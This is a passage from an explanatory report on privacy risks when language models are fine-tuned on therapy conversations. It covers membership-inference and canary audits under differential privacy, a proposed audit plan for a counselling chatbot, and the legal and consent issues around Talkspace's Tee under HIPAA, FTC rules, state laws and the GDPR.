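| Method | Unfamiliar data: no DP | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 | Familiar data: no DP | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
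|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Prefix tuning | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Last layer only | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

On unfamiliar data, LoRA's AUC fell from 0.93 without differential privacy to 0.64 at ε = 8, far below the ceiling for that budget.

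#### Familiar data leak more

At ε = 8, the average AUC over the four methods was 0.78 for familiar data and 0.73 for unfamiliar data. AUC was higher for familiar data in seven of the nine models. Last-layer training on Pythia 1B was an exception, with 0.70 for familiar data and 0.87 for unfamiliar data.

Marek and colleagues conclude that similarity explains the difference. Earlier exposure to the same text does not, because books that Pythia had trained on leaked no more than books it had never seen (0.76 and 0.77). A plausible reason is that a model already predicts familiar text well, so it has few general patterns left to learn from fine-tuning, and more of what it learns is specific to individual passages. In line with this, the loss on familiar data hardly improved during training while the attack's AUC kept rising.

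A developer might prefer a base model already trained on public support forums, because it starts out better at counselling. If this finding holds, such a model may also leak somewhat more about the clinic's clients.

#### An AUC above the theoretical ceiling

A privacy budget of ε = 0.1 allows an AUC of at most 0.525, but full fine-tuning at that budget had an AUC of 0.80 on computer code, and 0.76 and 0.77 on the two sets of books. Either the training did not provide the stated guarantee, or the test measured something other than the leakage of single passages.

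Three observations suggest that the test itself produced the high AUC for code. When the attacker used the original Pythia 1B as the reference, the AUC for code was only 0.52, close to the average of 0.51 for full fine-tuning on familiar data. With the shadow model, the AUC for code was slightly higher at ε = 0.1 than at ε = 8 (0.80 against 0.78), although the stronger noise at ε = 0.1 should hide more. The fine-tuned model also predicted new code slightly worse than the original did (a loss of 1.577 against 1.539), so it had probably learned little from the data.

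The shadow model may have trained on the texts that served as non-members, the flaw that inflated the results for distress classifiers. Marek and colleagues write that it trained on a different split of the fine-tuning data and that the attacker knows exactly how the data were split. They describe the attack in an appendix, where they specify a single reference model but not whether the non-members came from its training set.

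This flaw might not be enough to explain an AUC of 0.80. If the shadow model also trained at ε = 0.1, moving a text from one model's training set to the other's could change each model only slightly. The combined privacy budget would be 0.2, which would raise the AUC ceiling only to 0.55. For the flaw to explain 0.80, the shadow model would need to have trained with much less noise, or none.

Document length is another possible explanation. A book fills many 256-token passages. If the researchers put whole books on one side of the split, the attack could detect that the model had trained on a book, and the guarantee for a single passage does not prevent that. At ε = 0.1 per passage, 14 passages from one book would raise the ceiling to 0.80.

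The canary tests, which used no reference model, contain a similar anomaly. The researchers put ten-token prefixes in front of 1% of the passages and ranked each prefix against 256 alternatives, so the highest possible exposure was 8. After full fine-tuning on familiar data, the average exposure of random prefixes was 5.98 without differential privacy, 1.56 at ε = 8 and 3.74 at ε = 0.1. Marek and colleagues describe exposure at ε = 0.1 as close to guessing, which is true of LoRA but not of this case. All the random prefixes in a dataset used the same ten tokens, so noise that happened to favour those tokens could have raised the exposure of every canary at once.

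The cause is unclear, but repeating the attack on passages that neither model had trained on would test the most likely one. Until that is done, the results only weakly support the paper's advice that developers need an ε below 0.1, and they are weak evidence about which method leaks least at that budget.

The attack that uses the original model as its reference avoids the shadow-model problem. On unfamiliar data, its average AUC against LoRA was 0.66 without differential privacy and 0.51 at ε = 8. Across all four methods at ε = 8, its AUC was 0.55 on familiar data and 0.51 on unfamiliar data, so this test still shows a small effect of familiarity.

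### Stronger canaries for adapters

In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues at Google (2026) tested which canaries reveal the most. They fine-tuned a version of Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights on about 466,000 Enron emails, using LoRA for a single epoch. For each type of canary, they planted 3,000 texts among the emails and held out 3,000 similar ones.

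Their own canaries are emails that Gemma wrote at different temperatures. Temperature controls how often a model picks improbable tokens. At 0.8, the canaries read like ordinary office emails about a delayed propane delivery. At 2.0, they start normally and then dissolve into nonsense. The researchers compared these with five other types:

- random tokens;
- real Enron emails that the model had not trained on;
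- real openings with unusual endings written by a model;
- a pair of rare tokens repeated 30 times;
- a template filled with invented names, addresses, ages and jobs.

For membership inference, the attacker measured how much fine-tuning had raised each canary's log-probability. High-temperature canaries were the easiest to detect. Canaries made of random tokens worked badly unless they appeared 30 times, apparently because an adapter has too little capacity to learn them.

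The best temperature also depended on the adapter's size. In a one-billion-weight version of Gemma, temperatures of 0.8 to 1.0 worked best at rank 4, 1.5 at rank 16 and 2.0 at rank 64. An auditor who tested a small adapter with very unusual canaries could therefore miss leakage of more ordinary text.

Readable canaries were also easier to extract. The attacker gave the model the first 50 tokens of a canary and counted how often it completed the next ten, allowing up to five edits. The researchers subtracted successes on unused canaries to account for guessing. Canaries generated at temperatures of 0.8 to 1.5 gave the strongest results.

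#### Runs with almost no noise

Mitchell and colleagues then trained the smaller Gemma with DP-SGD but very little noise, about 0.4% of the clipping bound. Each canary appeared once. They expressed privacy as the distance, in standard deviations, between the attack scores of members and non-members. They treated a distance of 1.35 as worrying because it lets an attacker find 75% of members at a 25% false positive rate. Those rates imply an ε of at least ln 3, or about 1.1. The formal guarantee only limited the distance to about 13,000, or 572 under a more realistic assumption about how often each text was used, and neither limit provides any protection.

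Even so, only the new canaries exceeded 1.35, so an auditor using any of the older types would have passed a model with practically no formal protection. The results also suggest that clipping and a little noise already stop many attacks, as Mitchell and colleagues found when they added the same noise to an otherwise identical run. They still consider a clean audit necessary but often insufficient, and also recommend formal methods such as DP-SGD.

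#### Auditing synthetic text

A clinic that releases only synthetic dialogues can also audit the dialogues themselves. Mitchell and colleagues generated 100,000 emails from each fine-tuned model they tested this way, trained a second model on them, and checked whether the second model gave the planted canaries a higher probability than the unused ones. Small traces of a canary, spread over thousands of emails, can add up in the second model's weights.

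This attack found 32.7% of the canaries that were generated at a temperature of 2.0 and appeared ten times in the original training data, at a 1% false positive rate. An earlier attack based on pairs of neighbouring tokens found 1.5%. When the canaries appeared only three times, the new attack found 2.4%. Releasing synthetic text instead of the model gave considerable protection in these tests, but much less for details that clients or therapists repeat often.

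### An audit plan for a counselling model

Suppose ten clinics with 3,000 clients in total want to release a counselling chatbot. They have fine-tuned a public model with LoRA and claim person-level differential privacy at ε = 1.

#### Protected unit

The audit should test for leakage about whole clients rather than single sessions, because the clinics promised to protect clients. Each canary is therefore an invented client with a full set of sessions. Details should recur across her files as they do in real ones, with a brother's name in most transcripts and a paragraph of history that the therapist pastes from note to note. A language model can write these files from a description of the format, without seeing any real transcript.

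The auditor might plant 300 invented clients, called canaries, in the training data and keep 3,000 unused ones. Unused canaries don't affect training, so the auditor can easily keep many of them to estimate the false positive rate more precisely. The planted ones could affect the chatbot's advice, so they should be readable, and the clinics should compare the chatbot's quality with that of a version trained without them. The auditor should put stranger canaries in a second model that is trained with identical settings and never released.

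#### Matched outsiders

Invented clients may differ from real ones, so the audit also needs real clients left out of training. Before training, the clinics should set aside 300 clients at random and later compare them with 300 random clients from the training data. Random selection tends to balance diagnoses, therapists and dates between the two groups without matching by hand. Setting these clients aside reduces the training data by a tenth.

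The auditor can check the split by running an attack on the original public model. That model was not trained on either group's transcripts, so an AUC clearly different from 0.5 would mean that the groups differ. The auditor should also use the original model as the reference in the main attack. If the auditor also uses a shadow model, they must train it on a third group of clients.

Relatives the clinics know of should stay on the same side of the split. If the mother's sessions are in the training data and the teacher's are not, the model may have learned about Daniel's arrest from hers. The teacher would then look like a member of the training set, and the audit would underestimate the leakage.

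#### Attacker tiers

Results depend heavily on what the attacker knows, as they did for the family doctors' notes, so the auditor should report each tier separately.

| Attacker | What the attacker has | What the auditor tests |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | Public facts and the chatbot's replies | Whether replies reveal facts from planted files more often than facts from unused ones |
| Husband or employer | Other texts by the client, appointment details and the chatbot's replies | The same test with more detailed prompts |
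| Customer with programming access | Candidate transcripts or other texts by the client, and token probabilities | Membership inference and user inference |
| Thief or member of staff | The adapter and the public model | The strongest published attacks, with unlimited queries |

The clinics should include the last tier even if they plan to keep the adapter private, because someone might steal it. In a federated project, the audit should also cover the intermediate adapters.

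#### Release threshold

A rule based only on the lower bound for ε would make a small audit easier to pass, because with few canaries the bound is close to zero however much the model leaks. The clinics should instead require the audit to rule out leakage above a stated limit under the attacks it used.

For membership tests, auditors might set the false positive rate at 5% and require the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the true positive rate to be below 10%. With 300 planted clients, the model passes if the attack flags 19 or fewer. Guessing would flag about 15 on average, but the number varies by chance, so a model that leaks nothing would still fail roughly one test in eight. With only 100 planted clients, the model would fail even if the attack flagged five, the number expected from guessing, because the upper end of the interval would be 11.3%.

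The claim of ε = 1 needs a separate check. Suppose the attack flags 66 of the 300 planted clients and 150 of the 3,000 unused ones. The cautious ends of the confidence intervals for these two rates are about 17% and 5.8%, which gives a lower bound on ε of about 1.1. This is above the claimed value, so the guarantee is probably false and the clinics should look for an error in the training software.

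For the tiers with access only to replies, the threshold should be based on the facts the model reveals. The clinics might refuse to release the model if it revealed any planted client's diagnosis or relative's name significantly more often than it produced the equivalent fact for unused clients. They should also report results for rare stories separately, because an average over 300 clients can hide a few who are completely exposed.

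The auditor should choose the attacks, their settings and the thresholds before seeing any results. If the model fails and the developer retrains it, the next audit needs new canaries. Otherwise the developer could keep adjusting the training settings until the old canaries no longer showed up, while real clients remained exposed.

After release, the clinics should keep the list of planted and unused clients secret and store it with the adapter. When researchers publish a stronger attack, the auditor can then run it on the same model without retraining. In the Gemma experiments, training a model took four hours and attacking it took about ten minutes on the same hardware.

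## Consent, retention and the law

A developer can pass a privacy audit even if it had no right to use the messages its model was trained on. The audit also does not cover the original messages, which the developer may keep for years. Both problems arise at Talkspace, an online-therapy company that has trained a model on its patients' conversations.

### Talkspace's archive and its chatbot

Talkspace connects patients with therapists by text, audio and video, and stores what they exchange. In April 2026, Proof News' *Woman’s Talkspace therapy app sessions exposed in court* reported that chief executive Jon Cohen had told an investment conference the archive held 140 million messages and eight billion words.

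Talkspace used its data to build Tee, a chatbot it released in June 2026 for $19.99 a month. In an earnings call that February, the company told investors that it had "trained and fine-tuned" the model on its own mental-health data (Talkspace, 2026). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the material includes some 450 million pieces of data, among them diagnoses, treatment goals and appointment notes. When asked in 2025 about licensing the company's models to others, Cohen left the option open (Behavioral Health Business, *Talkspace Has Big Plans for Its LLMs*, 2025). The hospital company Universal Health Services has since bought Talkspace for $835 million (Pifer Parduhn, *‘A game changer’: UHS closes $835M Talkspace acquisition*, 2026).

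Accounts of the patients' consent differ. The Chamber's article describes the training data as anonymised interactions that users "had consented to share". But Talkspace's *Notice of Privacy Practices for Members* (2025) reserves the company's right to use de-identified information "for any purpose" without further consent, including to develop AI, unless it has agreed otherwise. Proof News found that the company's general privacy policy mentions using conversations to "develop new products". The policy lets people in the European Union opt out of some processing. Americans have no similar choice, but they can ask for deletion.

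These accounts are consistent only if consent means accepting the terms when joining. Accepting terms is weak consent when someone needs a therapist and finds this one through her insurance. In 2022, the company's chief legal officer had also told three US senators that treatment data were "strictly used for therapeutic purposes".

Neither the notice nor Talkspace's launch announcement explains how the company de-identified the messages or reports any test of whether Tee can reproduce them. So readers can't tell from these documents whether Tee leaks messages.

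### A transcript in court

The best-documented exposure of a Talkspace patient came from a lawsuit, not a model. A nurse practitioner lost her job at the US health system AdventHealth in 2021, when she was nearly nine months pregnant. She used Talkspace, a benefit her employer had provided, to discuss her worries about money and finding work. She later sued for pregnancy discrimination, and her therapist agreed to testify for her. Proof News reports that AdventHealth's lawyers then obtained a court order for her records and produced a transcript of every word she had typed to the therapist. The judge eventually ruled for AdventHealth.

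The court received the original messages, so differential privacy, federated training or a clean audit would have made no difference. She would have been just as exposed if Talkspace had never trained a model, because the transcript would still have existed. One of her lawyers pointed out that ordinary therapy leaves no written record of everything discussed, and a psychologist told Proof News that therapists may write only a few sentences about a session.

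Routine deletion could have protected her, but only if it happened before a court ordered the company to produce the records, because destroying them after that is unlawful. Training contributes indirectly to the risk, because a company that wants to train on transcripts has a reason to keep them.

US federal courts recognise a privilege for what patients tell their therapists, although a patient can lose it by relying on the therapy as evidence. Conversations with chatbots generally have no such protection, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). It cites a Washington Post review that found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years. In one, a teenager sued social media companies over harm to his mental health, and the companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, which included a question about what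 his father had meant by a remark about a possible settlement. The teenager's lawyer said the messages did not affect the outcome.

OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments and police in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. These accounts are a tiny share of its users, but the count excludes chats that investigators find by searching a phone or that opponents obtain in a lawsuit.

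Talkspace's *Tee Privacy Policy* (2026) allows the company to answer subpoenas and court orders, and states that Tee is not a therapist. A user who tells Tee about her drinking may therefore have less legal protection than if she had told a human therapist on Talkspace.

### What HIPAA covers

HIPAA applies to health plans, clearinghouses that process insurance claims, and care providers that bill electronically, but not to most consumer apps (Moen, 2026, *ai therapy apps and your privacy*). It also applies to business associates, which are companies that handle patients' data for these covered organisations. Talkspace is a business associate when the therapist is an independent contractor, as is the case for most of its patients, and is directly covered when it employs the therapist.

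HIPAA could therefore protect the island teacher's account of her panic attacks in her clinic's files but not in a companion app. Talkspace advertises "HIPAA-grade" privacy for Tee, but the phrase describes a standard the company set for itself and does not bring a product under HIPAA.

HIPAA gives extra protection to psychotherapy notes, but it defines them narrowly as a therapist's own notes about what was said in a session, kept separate from the rest of the patient's record, as in a private notebook. The definition excludes medicines, session times, test results, and summaries of the diagnosis, symptoms, treatment plan and progress. A progress note in the patient's file doesn't qualify, and a message archive that software creates automatically probably doesn't either, so most of the text a developer would want for training lacks the extra protection.

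Even covered records lose HIPAA's protection once they are de-identified. A business associate may de-identify records for its own use only if its contract with the provider allows it, but the patient is not a party to that contract.

#### A default that therapists control

SimplePractice says 250,000 therapists use its practice-management software. ClearHealthCosts (2026) reports that the company now keeps de-identified session transcripts by default for therapists who first turn on its AI note-taker on or after 16 June 2026. Earlier users are opted out unless they choose otherwise. Therapists can change the setting for all their clients, one client or one session.

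The company told ClearHealthCosts that it removes all 18 HIPAA identifiers from the transcripts, does not sell or share them, and uses them only to improve the instructions that guide its note-writing software. It also said that no AI system learns directly from them. If so, a session cannot end up in a model's weights, which removes the risks of extraction and membership inference, but the stored transcripts could still be stolen or re-identified. For therapists who opt out, the company deletes each transcript once the therapist has signed and locked the note or after seven days, whichever comes first, so writing notes with AI evidently doesn't require keeping transcripts permanently.

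Under this arrangement, a client relies on her therapist to tell her about the setting. In NPR's *Therapists are using AI to take notes*, a patient in Arkansas says she asked for time to research a recording tool, then noticed halfway through the session that her therapist was already using it. She found another therapist.

### The FTC and the states

The main federal regulator for apps not covered by HIPAA is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices. Its Health Breach Notification Rule requires many health apps to tell users about a breach. Under the version in force since 29 July 2024, a breach includes sharing health data without the user's permission.

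The FTC's best-known mental-health cases concern advertising rather than model training. In 2023 the FTC ordered the online-therapy company BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million for sharing users' email addresses and answers to health questions with companies such as Facebook, after promising to keep them private. In 2024 the telehealth company Cerebral agreed to pay more than $7 million after its tracking tools sent information about nearly 3.2 million people to outside platforms. Both orders restrict the use of health data for advertising.

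The same reasoning could still apply to a company that promises confidentiality and then trains on its users' messages. The FTC has also made companies delete models, including in 2021 Everalbum, a photo app that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. Deleting a whole model avoids doubt about whether unlearning has removed one person's data. But the FTC's power depends largely on what a company told its users, so a company that discloses training in its terms is harder to accuse of deception.

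States have begun to regulate mental-health chatbots directly. Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025, and a California legislator proposed a similar measure in January 2026. These bans restrict what a chatbot may do, but a company could still train on Illinois patients' messages to build a product for other states. The Illinois law's consent rule is more useful for privacy. Before using AI on a recorded or transcribed session, a therapist must get the client's written agreement to that specific use, and accepting general terms of use does not count.

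A 2025 Utah law limits when mental-health chatbot companies can sell or share users' identifiable health information and messages. The law is aimed at sharing data with others, so it may not stop a company from training its own model on that data.

*The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes how plaintiffs are also using older wiretapping laws against AI note-takers and voice assistants. These laws differ by state. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to its recording. Arkansas requires only one participant to agree, so the therapist in NPR's story may have complied with that law even if she betrayed her patient's trust.

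### Health data under the GDPR

Article 9 of the EU's GDPR bans the processing of health data and other "special categories" unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or the provision of care. Even when an exception applies, a company needs one of the ordinary legal grounds that the GDPR requires for processing any personal data.

Companies often rely on legitimate interest, a legal ground which requires weighing their purpose against the rights of the people concerned. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, discusses this ground at length for AI models in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The opinion accepts that developing a conversational assistant can be a legitimate interest, but it does not analyse Article 9. A developer with therapy transcripts also needs an exception under that article,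 and legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions.

The ban can also cover chat logs that mix sensitive and ordinary data. The board cites a ruling by the EU's top court that if a company collects the two together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. If a log contains months of questions about spreadsheets and one message about the user's drinking, Article 9 could apply to all of it.

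A clinic still needs an exception if it de-identifies the data first. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted in July, treat anonymising health data as a use of health data. A clinic can normally rely on the exception that covered its earlier use if its purpose has not changed. But a clinic that collected transcripts to treat people and now wants to build a commercial chatbot has changed its purpose, so it has to justify the anonymisation separately. Under HIPAA, by contrast, Talkspace can claim broad freedom to reuse data once it has de-identified them.

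The draft also tells companies not to call data "de-identified" if people can still be identified from it. Tee's privacy policy, which also covers European users, describes de-identified research data as having "direct identifiers such as name and contact details removed". The teacher's passage about the boatyard fire would meet that description even if readers could still work out who the teacher was.

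Daniel also has rights under the GDPR. Information about him is his personal data even though it is in his sister's file, and a separate article on criminal offences may also cover his arrest. But a clinic could hardly ask for his consent without revealing that his sister is in therapy.

#### The same data in different hands

In September 2025, the EU's top court ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that a dataset can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another (Joshi, Brookes and Young, 2026). For example, a hospital that sends coded records to an independent research institute might still be able to identify every patient, while the institute might have no realistic way to do so.

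The draft guidelines limit when a developer can treat data as anonymous. The developer must consider whether rogue employees, partners, friends or neighbours could re-identify someone, and should be cautious about assuming that nobody has a motive to do so. A contract that forbids re-identification is not enough by itself. If one person in a dataset remains identifiable and the developer does not handle that record separately, the GDPR applies to the whole dataset. According to Inside Privacy (2026), the consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026, so the final version may differ.

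### When a trained model counts as anonymous

If a model's weights contain personal data, the GDPR continues to apply to the model after training. The board rejected the idea that weights are always anonymous because they are only numbers. In its 2024 opinion, it set two conditions for an anonymous model:

- the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set is insignificant;
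- the likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, deliberately or by accident, is also insignificant.

Both conditions must hold for every person in the training data, taking into account all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use. A low average risk is therefore not enough if a few clients with rare stories are exposed. The board gives no number for "insignificant", so a regulator has to judge each model separately. It may accept weaker resistance to attack in a model that only a clinic's staff can use than in one that anybody can download.

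The model that Ronaghi and colleagues trained on family doctors' notes would almost certainly fail, since a patient's appointment details were enough to make it copy passages from her file. There would be a strong case for passing a model trained with person-level differential privacy at ε = 1. Many models fall in between. The board lists differential privacy and tests against extraction and membership inference as evidence, but does not treat either as sufficient. It also warns that a successful test shows resistance only to the attacks used.

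A personal adapter may be unable to qualify as anonymous. The board's example of a model that cannot be anonymous is one fine-tuned on a person's voice to imitate that person. An adapter trained on one user's messages to reproduce her habits and preferences is similar, so its operator should expect her rights, including erasure, to apply to the adapter file.

#### A comparison with and without one person

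The 2026 draft adds a test for cases in which nobody can trace how a system reached a conclusion about someone. The developer produces the output twice, once from the full dataset and once without that person's records. The output relates to the person if the inference works only with their records, but comes from general knowledge about the population if it works equally well without those records.

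Differential privacy uses the same comparison, between a model trained with a person's data and one trained without it. If a model trained without the teacher's transcripts also predicted that she is depressed, the prediction would therefore not make the original model's weights her personal data. The board still treats the prediction as personal data about her, so anyone who records or uses it must comply with the GDPR.

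The draft concerns anonymisation in general, but the 2024 opinion directs regulators to use the board's latest guidance on that subject when they assess models. The final version will probably affect how they apply the test to weights.

#### If the training was unlawful

A clinic that buys a chatbot may inherit its developer's legal problems. If the model still contains personal data, the European Data Protection Board expects the clinic to have checked that the developer obtained and used the data lawfully. If the model is truly anonymous, unlawful training does not by itself make later use of the model unlawful, although regulators can still act against the developer.

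The second rule gives developers a reason to invest in strong privacy protection. It may also allow a product to stay on the market even though patients never agreed to have their data used to train it. Differential privacy can limit what the model reveals about those patients, but it doesn't replace their consent.

### Training defaults and retention periods

Most people who confide in AI use general chatbots, where the company's settings often matter more than health law. These were the terms for adults with personal accounts in the policies that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had in force in late 2025:

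| Chatbot | Training on conversations | How long the company keeps them |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On unless the user turns it off | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with legal and security exceptions |
| Claude | The user chooses, in a notice with the switch already on | Up to five years if training is on; otherwise up to 30 days after deletion, with exceptions |
| Gemini | On unless the user turns off saved activity | 18 months by default; up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen, even after deletion |

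Companies revise these terms often, so anyone relying on them should check the current version. Turning training off usually affects only future training.

Business customers can get stricter terms from the same companies. Talkspace's Tee uses services from Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic for supporting tasks. According to Talkspace's policy, its contracts with these companies forbid them to train on its users' data, or to keep the data after processing unless the law requires it. Talkspace itself keeps Tee conversations for as long as it needs them for purposes that include running the service and resolving disputes, with no fixed limit.

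US courts are now considering how much users agree to by accepting such terms. In August 2026, OpenAI argued that a user could not sue over the sharing of her information because she had accepted its terms of use and privacy policy (MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026). A proposed class action filed the next month alleges that outside contractors read millions of ChatGPT conversations without consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). Another, filed in October, accuses the company of training on children's conversations without valid consent (Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*). These are allegations, but the cases could settle whether clicking to accept terms is sufficient consent for the use of such sensitive data.

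### Better care and meaningful consent

The best argument for training on real therapy data is that people already use chatbots for emotional support, and general models were not designed for it. Cohen told investors that a mental-health model must challenge distorted thinking, recognise delusions and identify danger as it arises. Models may learn some of this better from real sessions than from synthetic ones. Gong and colleagues found that synthetic clients respond too little to what a counsellor has just said. A $19.99 subscription is also far cheaper than weekly therapy for people who pay for it themselves.

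Talkspace already uses patients' messages to detect the risk of self-harm. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, its software has flagged about 32,000 members, with a reported accuracy of 83%, and sends an urgent alert to the therapist. More than half of those who stayed in care improved. Such alerts could save lives, but we can't tell how many from these figures, because there is no comparison group and the number of false alerts can't be worked out from the accuracy figure alone. To show that patients' messages made Tee better, Talkspace would have to compare it with an equally capable model trained without them. Its launch announcement for Tee contains no such comparison.

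AI notes have a clearer benefit. One therapist told NPR that her notes now take about two minutes per client instead of 15 to 20, though she also consults for the company that makes the tool. The company says it does not train on therapy content, so therapists can save this time without giving up their clients' transcripts for training.

Many objections concern how companies obtain consent more than training itself. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told NPR that a signed form does not show that someone made an informed choice, because people skip reading forms or feel pressured to agree. A psychologist interviewed for WHYY's *The future of AI-powered therapy is here and mostly unregulated* was reacting to a website that offered to buy recordings of therapy while its owners hid their identity. She did not object in principle to recording sessions, which therapists have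 long done to train their students, but her own clients had agreed to be recorded under very specific conditions.

A company could ask for comparably specific consent to train a model. It would ask separately from the terms of treatment, leave training off until the patient agreed, and give her the same care if she refused. It would tell her whether it might license the model or sell the archive, how long it would keep her words, and what it could still remove if she changed her mind. Fewer patients would probably agree, and those who did might differ from the rest, so the model could work less well for the people who refused. A developer should measure this drawback before using it as a reason not to ask.
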